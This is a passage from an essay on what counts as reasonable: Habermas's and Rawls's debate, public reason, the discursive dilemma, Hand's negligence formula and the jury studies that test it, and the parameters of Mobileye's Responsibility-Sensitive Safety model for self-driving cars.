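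Habermas also objected that rational choosers can only treat rights as one kind of good among others. In his view, a right is a relation between people that they enjoy only by exercising it. A norm is either valid or invalid and binds everyone equally, while goods are more or less attractive and compete with one another. This is a practical problem for anyone who scores options with a single number, because if freedom of speech adds a fixed number of points, a large enough rise in income will outweigh it. A designer can prevent this by ruling that liberty comes first, as Rawls did, but Habermas agreed with the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart that such a rule is hard to justify to someone who considers only their own interests.

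Habermas's most far-reaching criticism was about the veil of ignorance. Rawls lifts the veil in stages, as people write a constitution, pass laws and apply them. They learn more at each stage, and what they learn has to fit the principles they have already chosen. Habermas argued that a theorist could guarantee this only by foreseeing everything that citizens might later find morally important, including the information the veil had hidden. He preferred to begin with people's actual differences and let people broaden their views through argument. They could then criticise even the language others use to describe their own needs.

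Kędziora summarises the two main differences that Rawls named in his reply to Habermas. Habermas had a comprehensive doctrine, with a general account of meaning, truth and validity, while Rawls confined himself to political ideas that people with different philosophies could share. They also represented the moral point of view differently, Rawls through the original position and Habermas through an ideal discussion. Rawls denied that the original position made justice a matter for solitary thinkers. He wrote that citizens discuss justice together in civil society, in what he called an "omnilogue", where philosophers have no special authority.

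The charge that Habermas has a comprehensive doctrine is not very damaging, because citizens can accept a democratic constitution without studying the theory of language he used to defend it. A constitution that rests on a disputed religion, by contrast, gives some citizens a reason to reject it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar reply by Andrew Lister.

Rawls has a better answer to the worry about future learning. Reflective equilibrium lets people redesign the original position when they discover a mistake, so the theorist doesn't have to foresee everything. But this concedes a good deal to Habermas. Okin's objection to the "heads of families" came from an actual critic, and the parties behind the veil could not have made it.

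James Gordon Finlayson thinks Habermas and Rawls partly talked past each other, because Habermas read Rawls's theory as an account of right conduct in general when its subject was a society's main institutions. Kędziora defends Habermas's reading. Rawls first justifies principles of justice and then translates them into a constitution and laws, much as someone might turn morality into law. Habermas wanted law to have a separate source of legitimacy. Under his principle of democracy, a statute is legitimate only if all citizens can agree to it through a lawmaking process that is based on discussion and is itself established by law.

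### Public reason

Rawls's theory of public reason leaves room for actual argument. According to *Public Reason Revisited*, officials and candidates for office satisfy public reason when they act on the political conception of justice they consider most reasonable and use it to explain their fundamental political positions to other citizens. Rawls did not apply public reason to what he called the background culture, which includes civil associations, and he agreed that discussion there should be full and open. A congregation can discuss a law entirely in terms of scripture, but a judge cannot uphold it on that basis.

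*Public Reason And The Political Character Of Reasonableness* (1998) treats reasonableness as a standard that citizens invoke and dispute while arguing. They can use it both to select their own arguments and to criticise other people's. A purely descriptive theory, which equates the reasonable with whatever a community accepts, gives no grounds for criticising a corrupt regime that its people approve of. A purely ideal theory imposes a standard from above that reasonable people may reject.

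Public reason, which some writers now apply to software, limits the grounds for a decision but usually does not determine the decision. Two judges can offer acceptable reasons and still rule in opposite ways. A program could screen out arguments that cite scripture, but screening out arguments that other citizens could not reasonably accept would be much harder, because citizens often disagree about which arguments those are.

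### Whether the agreement has to be real

Habermas's objection combines at least four arguments, which need separate answers. The most direct one holds that terms are reasonable only if the people affected could accept them as free and equal people, and that what they could accept depends on how they understand their own lives, which outsiders often get wrong. It concludes that terms bind people only if they can accept them in actual public argument.

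But hypothetical agreement can clearly justify some things. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious stranger because the stranger would almost certainly consent. It was also clear without a debate that Servetus could not accept being burned at the stake. And no real debate could include everyone affected, since many norms will affect people not yet born. Habermas therefore allowed participants to speak for those who are absent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a real discussion might then consist of two people imagining everyone else's views, which is hardly better than one person doing so.

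Christopher McMahon found that "agreeing together" can mean two things. The first is that people judge a norm separately and reach the same conclusion. A computer could collect such judgements and look for a proposal that passes them all, and the Habermas Machine, which drafts group statements from individual opinions, does something similar. The second is a joint judgement, in which nobody can judge the norm until everyone else has. McMahon considered this incoherent, since nobody would have a reason of their own to judge the norm valid. The norm would also lose its validity as soon as one person departed from it, so nobody could tell that person they were wrong.

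A weaker form of the argument survives. Our guesses about what others could accept are unreliable, especially when their lives are unlike ours, so we should ask them and let them respond. Hypothetical agreement also doesn't commit anyone the way real agreement does. If a program shows that B would accept £500 after a fair discussion, that is evidence that £500 is fair, but B has not promised anything. Ronald Dworkin made a similar point against Rawls, that a hypothetical contract is not really a contract.

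Similarly, once the surgeon's patient wakes up and refuses further treatment, her refusal counts for more than any prediction that she would consent. In politics, one person's refusal cannot block a decision, or governments could not collect taxes. But it should at least require those in charge to reconsider and reply.

### An open list of reasons, and Perelman's audience

Another argument is that a reasonable decision has to respond to all the relevant reasons, but nobody can list these in advance, because people discover some of them, and settle whether they are relevant, by arguing. So a procedure with fixed inputs cannot fully capture what is reasonable. *Consensus and Power* (2002) similarly suggests that people may discover reasons through public argument. Habermas held that even the criteria for a good reason are open to discussion.

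The formula that divides the commission according to hours worked doesn't account for B's objection that he turned down another job so that he would be available. A programmer can add a term for this, perhaps by counting the lost wages. A then replies that he never asked B to turn anything down. The programmer has to decide whether the lost wages are relevant and how much weight they should have, which is what A and B disagree about. A language model would let B state his objection in his own words, but its output would still depend on some weighting of that objection, which A could dispute.

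Designers can add new reasons as inputs, but they need to learn about these reasons from someone and justify including them. It does not follow that every case needs a debate. If a hundred disputes raise only familiar considerations, a formula can settle all of them, and people can decide the hundred-and-first, in which somebody raises something new.

The philosopher Chaïm Perelman gave another reason to expect problems with a fixed list. He noticed that we speak of a rational deduction but a reasonable compromise, and rarely the reverse. Unlike the validity of a deduction, the persuasiveness of an argument depends on its audience. Perelman thought that what is reasonable also depends on the audience's beliefs and values, which vary with time and place. One of his examples was a consistent view that few people would call reasonable. The anarchist William Godwin held that he would be wrong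 to love his father more than other men unless he could prove that his father was better.

If Perelman is right, a designer who wants a system to give reasonable answers has to choose an audience. Sales staff might think it obvious that the person who closes the deal deserves most of the commission, while the people who find customers might not. Choosing either group as the audience partly settles the dispute in advance.

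This sounds like the descriptive view, which gives us no grounds to criticise a corrupt regime. Perelman tried to avoid the problem by saying that philosophers try to convince a universal audience, made up of all reasonable people. But each speaker has to imagine that audience, and people from different cultures will imagine it differently. Habermas would reply that we need real opponents to tell us when the audience we imagine merely shares our own views. This is a good reason to seek out opponents, although we may not find the ones we need.

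### Several reasonable answers

Rawls's burdens of judgement explain why reasonable people disagree, but they often still need a single answer that applies to everybody. None of them can justify imposing their own answer just because it is reasonable, since the others can say the same of theirs. So somebody needs political authority to choose. *Public Reason And The Political Character Of Reasonableness* even calls it unreasonable to insist that a political dispute has only one possible interpretation and solution.

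A formal procedure could return a set of answers instead of one, such as any share for B between £400 and £600. This is more honest than claiming to have found the exact figure, and it rules out the £0 that A originally had in mind. But A and B cannot divide the money until someone picks a number. The designer could automate this as well, by taking the midpoint or drawing a figure at random. Someone would then have to justify that method to whichever of them did worse under it.

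This argument holds almost entirely, but it shows a need for authority, not necessarily for more discussion. A legislature could authorise a formula for dividing commissions, and a court could apply it without reopening the question each time. Kędziora notes that for Rawls a law can be somewhat unjust and still legitimate if it comes from a just constitution. B might accept the result as legally binding while believing that he deserved £50 more.

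Habermas would add that the authority itself has to depend on public argument. He described democracy as having two parts: an unregulated public sphere, where citizens raise problems and form opinions, and formal institutions, such as parliaments and courts, that turn those opinions into binding decisions. When this works, citizens can see themselves as authors of the laws they obey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the legal scholar William Scheuerman's objection that Habermas never explained which institutions turn public opinion into administrative power or how they do it. This gap is serious for automated decisions because a legislature may authorise a system in very general terms while an official or a contractor chooses the threshold that decides most cases, and citizens may never hear about the choice.

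### Standards that stay open to revision

The last of the four arguments starts from human fallibility. People may later discover that a standard they now accept is unfair, either because circumstances change or because they begin to understand an old complaint. They often learn this from those who live under the standard. A standard can therefore be called reasonable only while people can still challenge and change it. Habermas similarly argued that the original position would give impartial results only if the concepts behind it could survive future moral learning.

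Defenders of automation can answer that software is easy to update. An agency could replace a formula overnight, whereas amending a constitution or persuading thousands of officials to change their habits may take years. Rawls's imaginary parties make a permanent choice, so a computer program is more open to revision than their agreement.

An update improves a system only if the people making the update know what was wrong. Suppose a firm checks its commission formula against recorded hours. It can correct every arithmetical error without learning that hours were a bad measure. Someone like B has to say so, and the firm has to treat this as an objection to the standard rather than a complaint about one result. The argument therefore still holds as a demand for contestation, meaning that the people affected must be able to start a revision, because the system's owner may have no reason to.

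A standard should be open to revision only within limits. B needs to know the terms before he does the work, and A could exploit a rule that anyone may reopen at any time. People can address both problems by applying a revised standard only to future cases, except where the old one caused serious wrong.

The four arguments require people to debate the standards but not each decision, so they leave considerable room for formal procedures, though actual argument has its own problems.

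### The discursive dilemma

Discussion may end without agreement. Capriati (2025), in *Fictional Mechanical Minds*, imagines three people in a library who disagree about whether to close a window. They could flip a coin, fight, vote, or leave the decision to someone better informed, such as the person sitting nearest the window. He mentions debate only as something that may come before the vote. Debate can change what people want, but if they still disagree, they need another way to decide.

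Voting on reasons as well as results creates another problem, which philosophers call the discursive dilemma. Suppose three judges must decide whether A owes B part of the commission. They all accept that A owes B a share if and only if the two agreed to share it and B did his part of the work.

| | They agreed to share | B did his part | A owes B a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
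| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority is not, because two of the three judges accept each premise and two reject the conclusion that follows from the premises. A has to pay if the court votes on the premises and draws the conclusion, but not if it votes only on the conclusion.

Public reason seems to favour voting on the premises, because the court can then give A and B reasons that support its verdict. If the judges voted directly on the verdict, the court would have to tell B that he had lost even though most judges thought there was an agreement and most thought he had kept to it. But voting on the premises makes A pay when two of the three judges believe he owes nothing. It also tempts Judge 2 to pretend he believes there was no agreement, because that premise would then fail and he would get the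 verdict he wants.

More discussion might help. The conflict would disappear if any one of the judges changed their mind about either premise. Of the six possible changes, two would make A pay and four would not, so the outcome depends on who persuades whom. And if the evidence is mixed, three conscientious judges may keep the opinions they started with.

The problem extends beyond majority voting. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no method of combining judgements on connected questions like these can meet four conditions at once. The conditions are that the method works for every combination of consistent individual views, counts everyone equally, decides each question by the same rule using only the votes on that question, and always produces a complete and consistent set of collective judgements. A court that votes on premises gives up the third condition, because it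 does not decide the conclusion by votes on the conclusion itself.

The example of the three judges shows that a group may have no single view until it adopts a rule for forming one. The rule is a formal procedure, and the choice of rule can decide the case. The judges should therefore choose it behind a small veil of ignorance, before they know how the votes will fall. The example does not justify the stronger doubt, raised by William Riker and other critics, about whether there is any common good for democratic decisions to serve, since there may well be a correct answer to whether A and B had an agreement.

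### Unequal debaters

People also enter debates with unequal power. A may have a lawyer, spare time and confidence in speaking, while B has none of these. If they argue until one of them gives in, B could end up with £200 when a simple formula would have given him £500, and A could then claim that B had accepted the terms in open discussion.

Habermas's own account of public debate is open to this objection. His first major book described how people in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries met in coffee houses, salons and literary societies to discuss novels and, later, politics. They were supposed to set rank aside and consider only the arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nearly all of them were educated men with property. Oskar Negt and Alexander Kluge criticised Habermas for paying too little attention to the exclusion of workers, and Joan Landes made the same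 criticism about women.

Including everyone in the debate does not fully solve the problem. The political theorist Iris Marion Young argued that the usual norms of debate favour people who speak in a formal, general and unemotional way, so others may be heard but not taken seriously. Amy Allen criticised the theory behind the norms, because Habermas defended them with an account of modernisation that she thought treated European modernity as more advanced than other ways of life. The powerful can also use the word "reasonable" against people. *Public Reason And The Political Character Of Reasonableness* cites a study by Hicks and Glenn, who found that the United States Supreme Court had used the standard of reasonableness in sexual harassment cases to justify contradictory decisions and to defend processes that routinely silenced women and minority plaintiffs.

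Deliberative democrats, who think that political decisions should come from public discussion, can reply that these criticisms rely on the deliberative ideal itself. We can fault a debate that silences women because it breaks Alexy's rules. Deliberative democrats have also proposed remedies. Nancy Fraser described groups of excluded people who first develop their arguments among themselves, and Habermas came to accept that a society has many overlapping public spheres rather than one. His system of basic rights includes a right to the living conditions people need to use their other rights. Organisers of citizens' assemblies often choose members by lot and employ facilitators so that the loudest people do not dominate.

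These replies successfully defend the ideal, but they weaken the case for trusting actual debates. We can recognise an unfair debate only by comparing it with the one people would have had as equals, which is a hypothetical test like Rawls's. B's acceptance of £200 is weak evidence that the sum is reasonable if he was tired or afraid of losing his job. A formula can protect him because its result does not depend on how well he speaks.

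The formula would not protect B from inequality in the discussion where the firm chose it. If people like A dominated that discussion, they could have picked a measure that favours whoever signs the contract, and B would then lose every time without an argument. Deliberative democrats therefore have good reason to worry most about who takes part when people choose or revise a standard, since a mistake there affects every later case.

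## The negligence formula: reasonable care as cost against expected harm

People are negligent in law when they fail to take reasonable care, and they may then have to pay for the resulting harm. Judges therefore have to decide what counts as reasonable in a great many ordinary accidents. American judges have had a formula for this since 1947, when Judge Learned Hand set it out in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* for the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York. The formula compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent, so it is an example of specifying.

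### The sinking of the *Anna C*

On 4 January 1944, the barge *Anna C* was moored at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour. Five more barges were tied in a row from her side out into the river. The tug *Carroll* came to fetch a barge from the next pier, and two men from the tug readjusted the *Anna C*'s mooring lines before casting off another line that blocked the way. Her lines failed soon afterwards, and all six barges drifted downriver until the *Anna C* hit a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole near her bottom. Two tugs with pumps came to help and could have kept her afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and she sank. Her bargee, the man who looked after her, had gone ashore 21 hours before she broke loose, and he later made up a story to explain his absence.

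Conners Marine, which owned the barge, claimed damages, and the court had to decide whether Conners had been careless too. Hand reviewed a century of cases about absent bargees and concluded that they followed no general rule. He thought there could not be one, because an owner's duty depends on three things that vary with time and place: the probability P that the barge will break away, the loss L if it does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who omits the precautions is liable if

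B < P × L.

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He reasoned that a storm or a crowded harbour increases the danger, but that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison", so the bargee has to go ashore sometimes. He left open whether a bargee had to stay aboard at night, and thought the custom of the harbour might settle it. The court held only that Conners should have had somebody aboard during daylight working hours, unless the bargee had an excuse. Conners recovered all its losses from the collision but only two-thirds of its losses from the sinking.

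Hand used algebra to explain why a fixed rule would not work. His formula is a standard that names the factors to be weighed, and it works like a rule only after someone has supplied numbers for them.

### Working the formula

Suppose a precaution costs $100. Without it, there is a one in 500 chance (0.002) of an accident that would cost $40,000. The expected harm is 0.002 × $40,000 = $80, which is less than $100, so the owner can leave the precaution out. If the accident would cost $60,000, the expected harm rises to $120 and the owner must take the precaution. The answer changes when the cost of the accident, L, reaches $50,000.

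This calculation assumes that the precaution removes the risk entirely. If it only halves the probability, it prevents just $60 of expected harm in the second case, and the owner does not have to take it. So B should be compared with the *reduction* in expected harm. Even in the *Anna C* case, Hand saw no reason to think that the tug's men would have listened to the bargee, so having him aboard would have made the barge less likely to sink after breaking away, but no less likely to break away. A programmer who copied Hand's definition of P would therefore measure the wrong probability for that case.

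L includes other people's losses, so the formula is not a test of self-interest. Suppose only $15,000 of the $60,000 loss would fall on the owner. If he cared about nobody else and expected never to pay for their losses, he would compare the $100 precaution with his own expected loss of $30 and leave the barge unattended. Under Hand's formula, he has to count the whole $60,000. Following the formula means choosing the course with the lowest total cost, no matter who bears it. Sibley's A, who gave B's claim no weight, would not be following it.

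Someone still has to decide what the losses are worth. If L measures lost earnings, an accident costs more when the victim is a banker than when she is a cleaner, and the same driving could be negligent in one neighbourhood and acceptable in another. Richard Posner, who did most to build an economic theory of negligence on Hand's formula, accepted that injuries to people are hard to value in money. *The Empirical Reasonable Person* (Jaeger, 2021) recounts that he thought this was why courts had to make do with "rough judgments". His supporters hope that better measurement will gradually replace these judgments, but people would still have to choose whether to count earnings or happiness.

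### One person's safety and another's convenience

Gregory Keating argued in *Reasonableness and Rationality in Negligence Theory* (1996) that a test like Hand's can count everybody's losses and still fail to be reasonable. In a passage that Jaeger quotes, Keating describes due care, in the economic view, as what "a single rational actor would take" if she bore both the costs and the benefits of a risk. One person can sensibly trade a little of her own safety for convenience, as we do when we cross a road to save time. In a negligence case, however, the convenience usually goes to one person and the danger to another. Keating drew on Rawls's distinction between the reasonable and the rational to argue that this is a question of fair terms between people, and that one person's safety should not be traded for another's convenience just because the total benefits exceed the total costs.

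A delivery firm, for example, could save time by letting its vans speed down a residential street. Each of its 2,000 customers would gain ten cents' worth of convenience a day, so driving slowly costs $200 a day (B). Speeding adds a daily chance of one in 100,000 that a van will kill a resident. If we price a death at $10 million, the expected harm is $100 a day (PL). B is larger than PL, so under the formula the firm may speed. Over ten years, the chance that speeding kills someone is about 3.6%, though no customer gains more than ten cents a day.

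Defenders of the formula can reply that nobody can avoid such trades. All driving puts pedestrians at some risk, and a rule against ever exchanging safety for convenience would ban deliveries altogether. Posner wrote that there is no occasion to condemn someone for failing to prevent an accident if preventing it would have used up excessive resources. Most people are also sometimes customers and sometimes pedestrians, so if courts minimise total costs in every case, nearly everyone can expect to gain over a lifetime. Applying Harsanyi's argument about the original position, defenders can therefore conclude that people who did not know which side of an accident they would be on would choose Hand's formula.

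I think the first reply shows that Keating needs a limit on these trades rather than a ban. The second is convincing when people impose similar risks on one another, as drivers on the same road do. It is much weaker if the residents cannot afford the deliveries, or if a factory endangers the same few streets for decades. The formula also leaves the victim without compensation whenever the precaution would have cost more than the expected harm. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The delivery firm would have the same reason to speed, since $100 in expected damages is still less than $200, but it would have to pay the victim's family. So even someone who fully accepts the economic goal still has to decide who should bear the remaining losses.

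A designer could build Keating's objection into the formula by multiplying expected harm by three, to give safety extra weight. The firm would then have to slow down, because the $200 of convenience is less than the $300 of weighted harm. If it doubled its customers, though, the convenience would be worth $400 and it could speed again. The formula could instead compare individuals rather than totals. If 200 people live on the street, each bears 50 cents of expected harm a day, which is more than any customer's ten cents, and the firm must slow down however many customers it has. But if 2,000 people live there, each bears only five cents, and the firm may speed even though a death is as likely as before. Each version is a valid formal procedure, but reasonable people could object to any of them, and choosing between them takes the kind of argument that Rawls and Habermas described.

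### What jurors do with the numbers

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, lists the likelihood of harm, its severity and the burden of precautions as primary factors, but does not make Hand's inequality the test. American jurors rarely hear of the formula. Judges usually tell them to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done. The legal scholar Stephen Gilles suggested that jurors who hear only this instruction will match the results of cost-benefit analysis at least as often as jurors who are told about the formula.

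Jaeger tested how lay people reason by asking 99 US residents to act as jurors in four invented cases, under a standard Delaware negligence instruction. In each case, a company had decided against a precaution that would have prevented an injury. One company bought ordinary trucks for hauling chemicals instead of ones with reinforced sides, and a man suffered burns in a crash. Participants learned that either 10% or 90% of others in the company's position would have bought the safer trucks, and that these trucks would save society an expected $50,000 and cost either $25,000 or $75,000 extra. Anyone using Hand's formula should blame the company at the lower price but not the higher one, whatever other companies do.

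Participants paid attention to custom instead. They found the company negligent 77% of the time when most others would have taken the precaution, and 49% of the time when few would. The cost made no statistically significant difference. Jaeger repeated the experiment with 111 new people and more extreme costs, so that the precaution cost either a ninth of the expected harm or nine times as much. Custom still made a difference (77% against 59%), and cost still made no significant difference. Across both experiments, he reports that participants found the company negligent in 66.5% of cases where the precaution was worth its cost and 63.3% where it was not.

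But custom did not explain every judgment. In the first experiment, only 19 of the 99 participants followed it in all four cases. Five followed cost-benefit analysis in all four, and the other 75 did neither. Even when the precaution was both unusual and too expensive to be worthwhile, 42% found negligence. To test whether people demand average care or something closer to the care of the most careful tenth, Jaeger ran two further experiments, with 60 and 53 participants, in which the share of people who would have been more careful ranged from 0% to 90%. The answer was unclear because negligence ratings rose fairly steadily with that share, with no obvious jump.

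The instruction defined negligence as a lack of "ordinary care", which may have influenced these results. In *The Nature of Reasonableness* (2025), Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues note that a defender of the economic view could say this wording steered people towards custom. They also point out that the instruction was typical of what real jurors hear. Training also seems to matter. When Jaeger tried his materials on a small class of law and economics students, nearly all applied the purely economic test.

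Most law professors do not share those students' view. Tobia and colleagues describe a survey that asked more than 600 of them what should generally inform legal judgements of reasonableness. About 84% accepted or leaned towards considering what is customary, 70% what is good (for example, just or fair), and only 40% what is efficient. Lay people may resent cost-benefit calculations. In experiments by the economist Kip Viscusi, participants often imposed punitive damages on companies that had carried out an explicit cost-benefit analysis. This fits Keating's argument, although participants may simply have disliked seeing a price put on injuries.

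### Between the average and the ideal

If people do not compare costs and benefits, they may be combining what is usual with what is good. Tobia tested this in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (2018) by asking some participants for the average amount of something, others for the ideal amount, and others for the reasonable amount. The reasonable amount tended to fall between the average and the ideal. For example, participants thought that shops accept returns for four weeks on average, that six weeks would be ideal, and that five would be legally reasonable.

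Tobia and colleagues later put 33 such questions to 2,351 people in ten countries: Brazil, Colombia, Germany, India, Italy, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and the United States. They compared the median answers of the three groups within each country. In nine countries, the reasonable amount was between the average and the ideal, or equal to one of them, for at least 85% of the questions. In India this was true of only 30%, which is no better than chance. The Indian answers were odd in other ways too. For example, the "ideal" percentage of pupils who are bullied was higher than the average one.

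The pattern looks weaker without ties, which counted in favour of the theory. Americans, for example, gave 24 hours as the average, the ideal and the reasonable notice for a landlord to give before entering a flat. Without ties, the proportion supporting the theory stays above half in eight countries but falls to 48.5% in Lithuania and to zero in India. The evidence still makes it unlikely that "reasonable" just means "average" or "ideal" in most of these places.

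It is tempting to treat this blend as a formula of its own:

reasonable = average + w × (ideal − average),

where w is the weight on the ideal. With w at 0 the reasonable amount is the average, and with w at 1 it is the ideal. The published figures let us work out w for particular questions. The American figures below are means from the 2018 study, and the others are medians from the 2025 one.

| Question | Average | Reasonable | Ideal | w |
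|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books read in a year (Spain) | 5 | 6 | 12 | 0.14 |
| Servings of vegetables in a month (US) | 34 | 46 | 68 | 0.35 |
| Hours of television in a day (US) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Loud events a year near a quiet neighbourhood (Italy) | 30 | 20 | 12 | 0.56 |
| Unexpected costs on a $10,000 building project (US) | $2,500 | $1,700 | $1,300 | 0.67 |
| Weeks of waiting for a criminal trial (Germany) | 20 | 6 | 4 | 0.88 |

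These weights are rough because each one compares different groups of people, but they range much too widely for a single value of w to work. People seem to stay close to the average for reading and insist on something near the ideal for criminal trials, where a delay can do serious harm. So the blend becomes a formal decision procedure only after someone has set a weight for each subject. They could choose the weights or estimate them from surveys, but with survey estimates they would be predicting people's verdicts rather than specifying criteria. They would also need a cut-off for how far conduct can depart from the reasonable amount before it counts as unreasonable. A court needs that cut-off to reach a verdict, and Tobia and colleagues did not test where people would put it.

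A standard set by blending the average with the ideal also lets people loosen their own duty by behaving worse. In the 2018 study, the average notice from a landlord was 28 hours, the ideal was 35 and the reasonable amount was 32, which makes w about 0.57. If the average fell to 14 hours, with the same weight and the same ideal, the reasonable notice would drop to 26 hours. Hand refused to let an industry lower its duty this way in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugs that lacked reliable radios. He accepted that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but held that some precautions are so important that nobody can excuse leaving them out by showing that everyone else does.

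Tobia discusses the objection that a purely statistical standard, by copying common behaviour, would excuse widespread carelessness and racism. The ideal half of the blend is supposed to correct for this, but it can do so only as far as people's ideals are sound. The surveys do not record why respondents think an amount is ideal. They could have had efficiency, fairness or something else in mind.

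### Which reasonable person

To judge what a reasonable person would do, a juror must first imagine one and decide how much that person resembles the defendant. Wu, Zhang and Gerstenberg studied this in *How to make a reasonable person* (2026), using 11 fictional cases. In one, Nadia's violent husband came home drunk, threatened to kill her and began hitting her, and she shot him with the revolver he kept under the bed. For each defendant, they listed five demographic facts, five preferences or personality traits, and five actions. A first group of 150 Americans rated how normal each feature was, how much control the defendant had over it, and how relevant it was to the outcome.

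The researchers then divided another 200 people into four groups of 50. One group chose which features a reasonable person in the same situation would share, and kept 59% of them. Another group chose which features a reasonable person would not have, and picked only 6%, nearly all of them actions. People tended to keep what was normal, and to change what was abnormal and under the defendant's control. Many features were on neither list, which suggests that people imagine only as much of a person as the case requires. By contrast, the careful owner in Hand's formula has only one characteristic, the ability to compare B with PL.

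A third group rated whether particular versions of the reasonable person, such as a reasonable woman or a reasonable timid person, were the right ones to consider. On a scale from 0 to 100, a generic reasonable person averaged 68, versions with a demographic feature 55, and versions with a personality trait or preference 52. (The remaining group chose what to change so that the harm would not have happened.) The averages of 55 and 52 are misleading, because Wu and colleagues found that many answers were near 0 or 100. A designer who programmed in the average would adopt a middling position that few participants held. Rawls in 1951 would have excluded many of these verdicts as disputed. The choice between a reasonable person and a reasonable woman could decide a case like Nadia's, so somebody has to make it openly and give a reason.

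### Whether usage can refute a formula

These experiments count against the claim that ordinary jurors would apply Hand's formula if they had the figures. Jaeger gave participants the figures, and this made no detectable difference. But Hand's formula may also be a proposal about how people *should* decide, in which case a survey alone cannot refute it. Lord Reed, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, made a similar point in 2014 about the "man on the Clapham omnibus", the traditional British name for the reasonable person. He thought it would be irrelevant to call real passengers to testify about what they would have done, because the court has to apply a legal standard.

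Lay judgements can be mistaken. Tobia and colleagues describe an experiment in which mock jurors assessed how therapists had dealt with a possibly dangerous patient. Jurors who knew that the patient had later become violent found the therapist negligent 24% of the time, compared with 6% for those told that there had been no violence and 9% for those told nothing about the outcome. The therapists could not have known the outcome, so most of this difference looks like an error, although some psychologists think that judging by results has its uses. Hand's formula avoids the problem if we estimate P from what people knew beforehand. Anyone who builds a system to reproduce lay verdicts, as some researchers have tried to do with language models, will reproduce this error too unless they correct for it.

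Usage still deserves some weight, for two reasons. First, the law tells people to take reasonable care, usually without giving a formula, and they have to work out what this means before an accident happens. They could not do that if courts privately meant something that hardly anybody understands by the phrase. Rawls made a related demand when he required principles of justice to be public. Second, reasonable terms are ones that others could accept, and jurors' disregard for cost-benefit analysis, even when it is presented to them, is some evidence that they do not accept it as the test.

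That evidence is fairly weak. Jaeger's participants read only a few short paragraphs and could not hear the case for the formula or argue about it, and the students who had studied it liked it. The result also gives Keating little support. A juror who blames a company because 90% of its competitors are more careful is not asking whether the victim could accept the risk, and would presumably be more lenient if all the competitors became equally careless. The experiments show that Hand's formula departs from what most people expect, and roughly where. Anyone who wants to use it, in a courtroom or in software, has to defend that difference to the people who will live with the risk. In 1947 Conners could at least argue with the court about the custom of the harbour and the bargee's excuse. People would lose that opportunity if a designer fixed B, P and L in advance and gave them no way to dispute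 the values.

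## Safe-distance rules for automated driving

The law tells a motorway driver to take reasonable care, but leaves her to judge how far to stay behind the car in front. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), researchers at the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposed formulas for calculating this distance in automated cars. They described their system, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), as one interpretation of the duty of care, and accepted that the norms behind that duty are fluid and that courts clarify them one accident at a time.

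No car can be guaranteed never to be in a crash, because a car surrounded by traffic cannot avoid a neighbour who swerves into it. RSS therefore aims for a car that never *causes* an accident and allows for other people's reasonable mistakes. The formulas also had to let the car make progress. A designer could, for example, define careful driving as changing lanes only when nobody else will have to slow down. This rule is easy to program, but the car would block traffic, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues thought most societies would find it overcautious.

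Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) started from five rules that a driving instructor might give: do not hit someone from behind; do not cut in recklessly; right of way is given, not taken; be careful where you cannot see far; and if you can avoid an accident without causing another, you must. The best-known formula in RSS comes from the first rule.

### The minimum following distance

The rear car needs a gap large enough for the worst case that its designers plan for. In this case the front car suddenly brakes hard, and the rear car takes a moment to react and happens to be accelerating during that moment. The smallest safe gap is

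vt + ½at² + (v + at)² ÷ 2b − u² ÷ 2m

where v is the rear car's speed, u the front car's speed, t the rear car's reaction time, a the most it might accelerate during that time, b the least it will brake afterwards, and m the most the front car will brake. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres a second, about 67 miles an hour. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to react and might accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, while the front car might brake at 8. The table gives the result in metres for two values of b.

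| Part of the formula | Meaning | b = 4 | b = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| vt | Distance the rear car covers at its original speed while reacting | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| ½at² | Extra distance because it is accelerating | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (v + at)² ÷ 2b | Distance it then needs to stop, from 31.5 metres a second | 124.0 | 82.7 |
| u² ÷ 2m | Distance the front car needs to stop, which we subtract | −56.3 | −56.3 |
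| Minimum gap | | about 83 | about 42 |

Raising the rear car's braking, b, from 4 to 6 halves the gap, and the formula is equally correct for both values. It gives the gap for a given level of braking, but not the level of braking we can reasonably ask for. The value chosen for b is a commitment about how hard the car will brake when it has to, and most cars on a dry road could brake harder than either figure.

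The choice of b also affects other people. If cars are five metres long and all keep the minimum gap, one lane carries about 1,200 cars an hour when b is 4 and about 2,300 when b is 6. The higher value shortens everyone's journey, but it makes stops rougher for passengers and leaves less room for error. If a car keeps the 42-metre gap but worn tyres limit its braking to 4, in the worst case it will hit the stationary car in front at about 18 metres a second, or 41 miles an hour. Hand's formula tries to weigh a similar trade-off between safety and convenience explicitly, but RSS leaves it implicit in the value of b.

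The front car's braking raises the same problem, because the guarantee fails if it brakes harder than m. A designer could make m very large to be safe, but the rear car would then have to treat every moving car as if it were standing still. With b at 4, the gap would grow to 139 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that the parameters should be "determined to some reasonable values by regulation". Applying their definition of "reasonable" therefore requires a judgement about which values are reasonable. They were open about this and wanted the discussion with regulators to happen early.

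### Blame and proof

RSS also assigns responsibility for a crash. When the gap falls below the minimum, the situation is "dangerous", and the rear car must make a "proper response". While reacting, it may accelerate by at most a, and it must then brake by at least b until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If two cars collide and one of them did not respond properly, that one is responsible.

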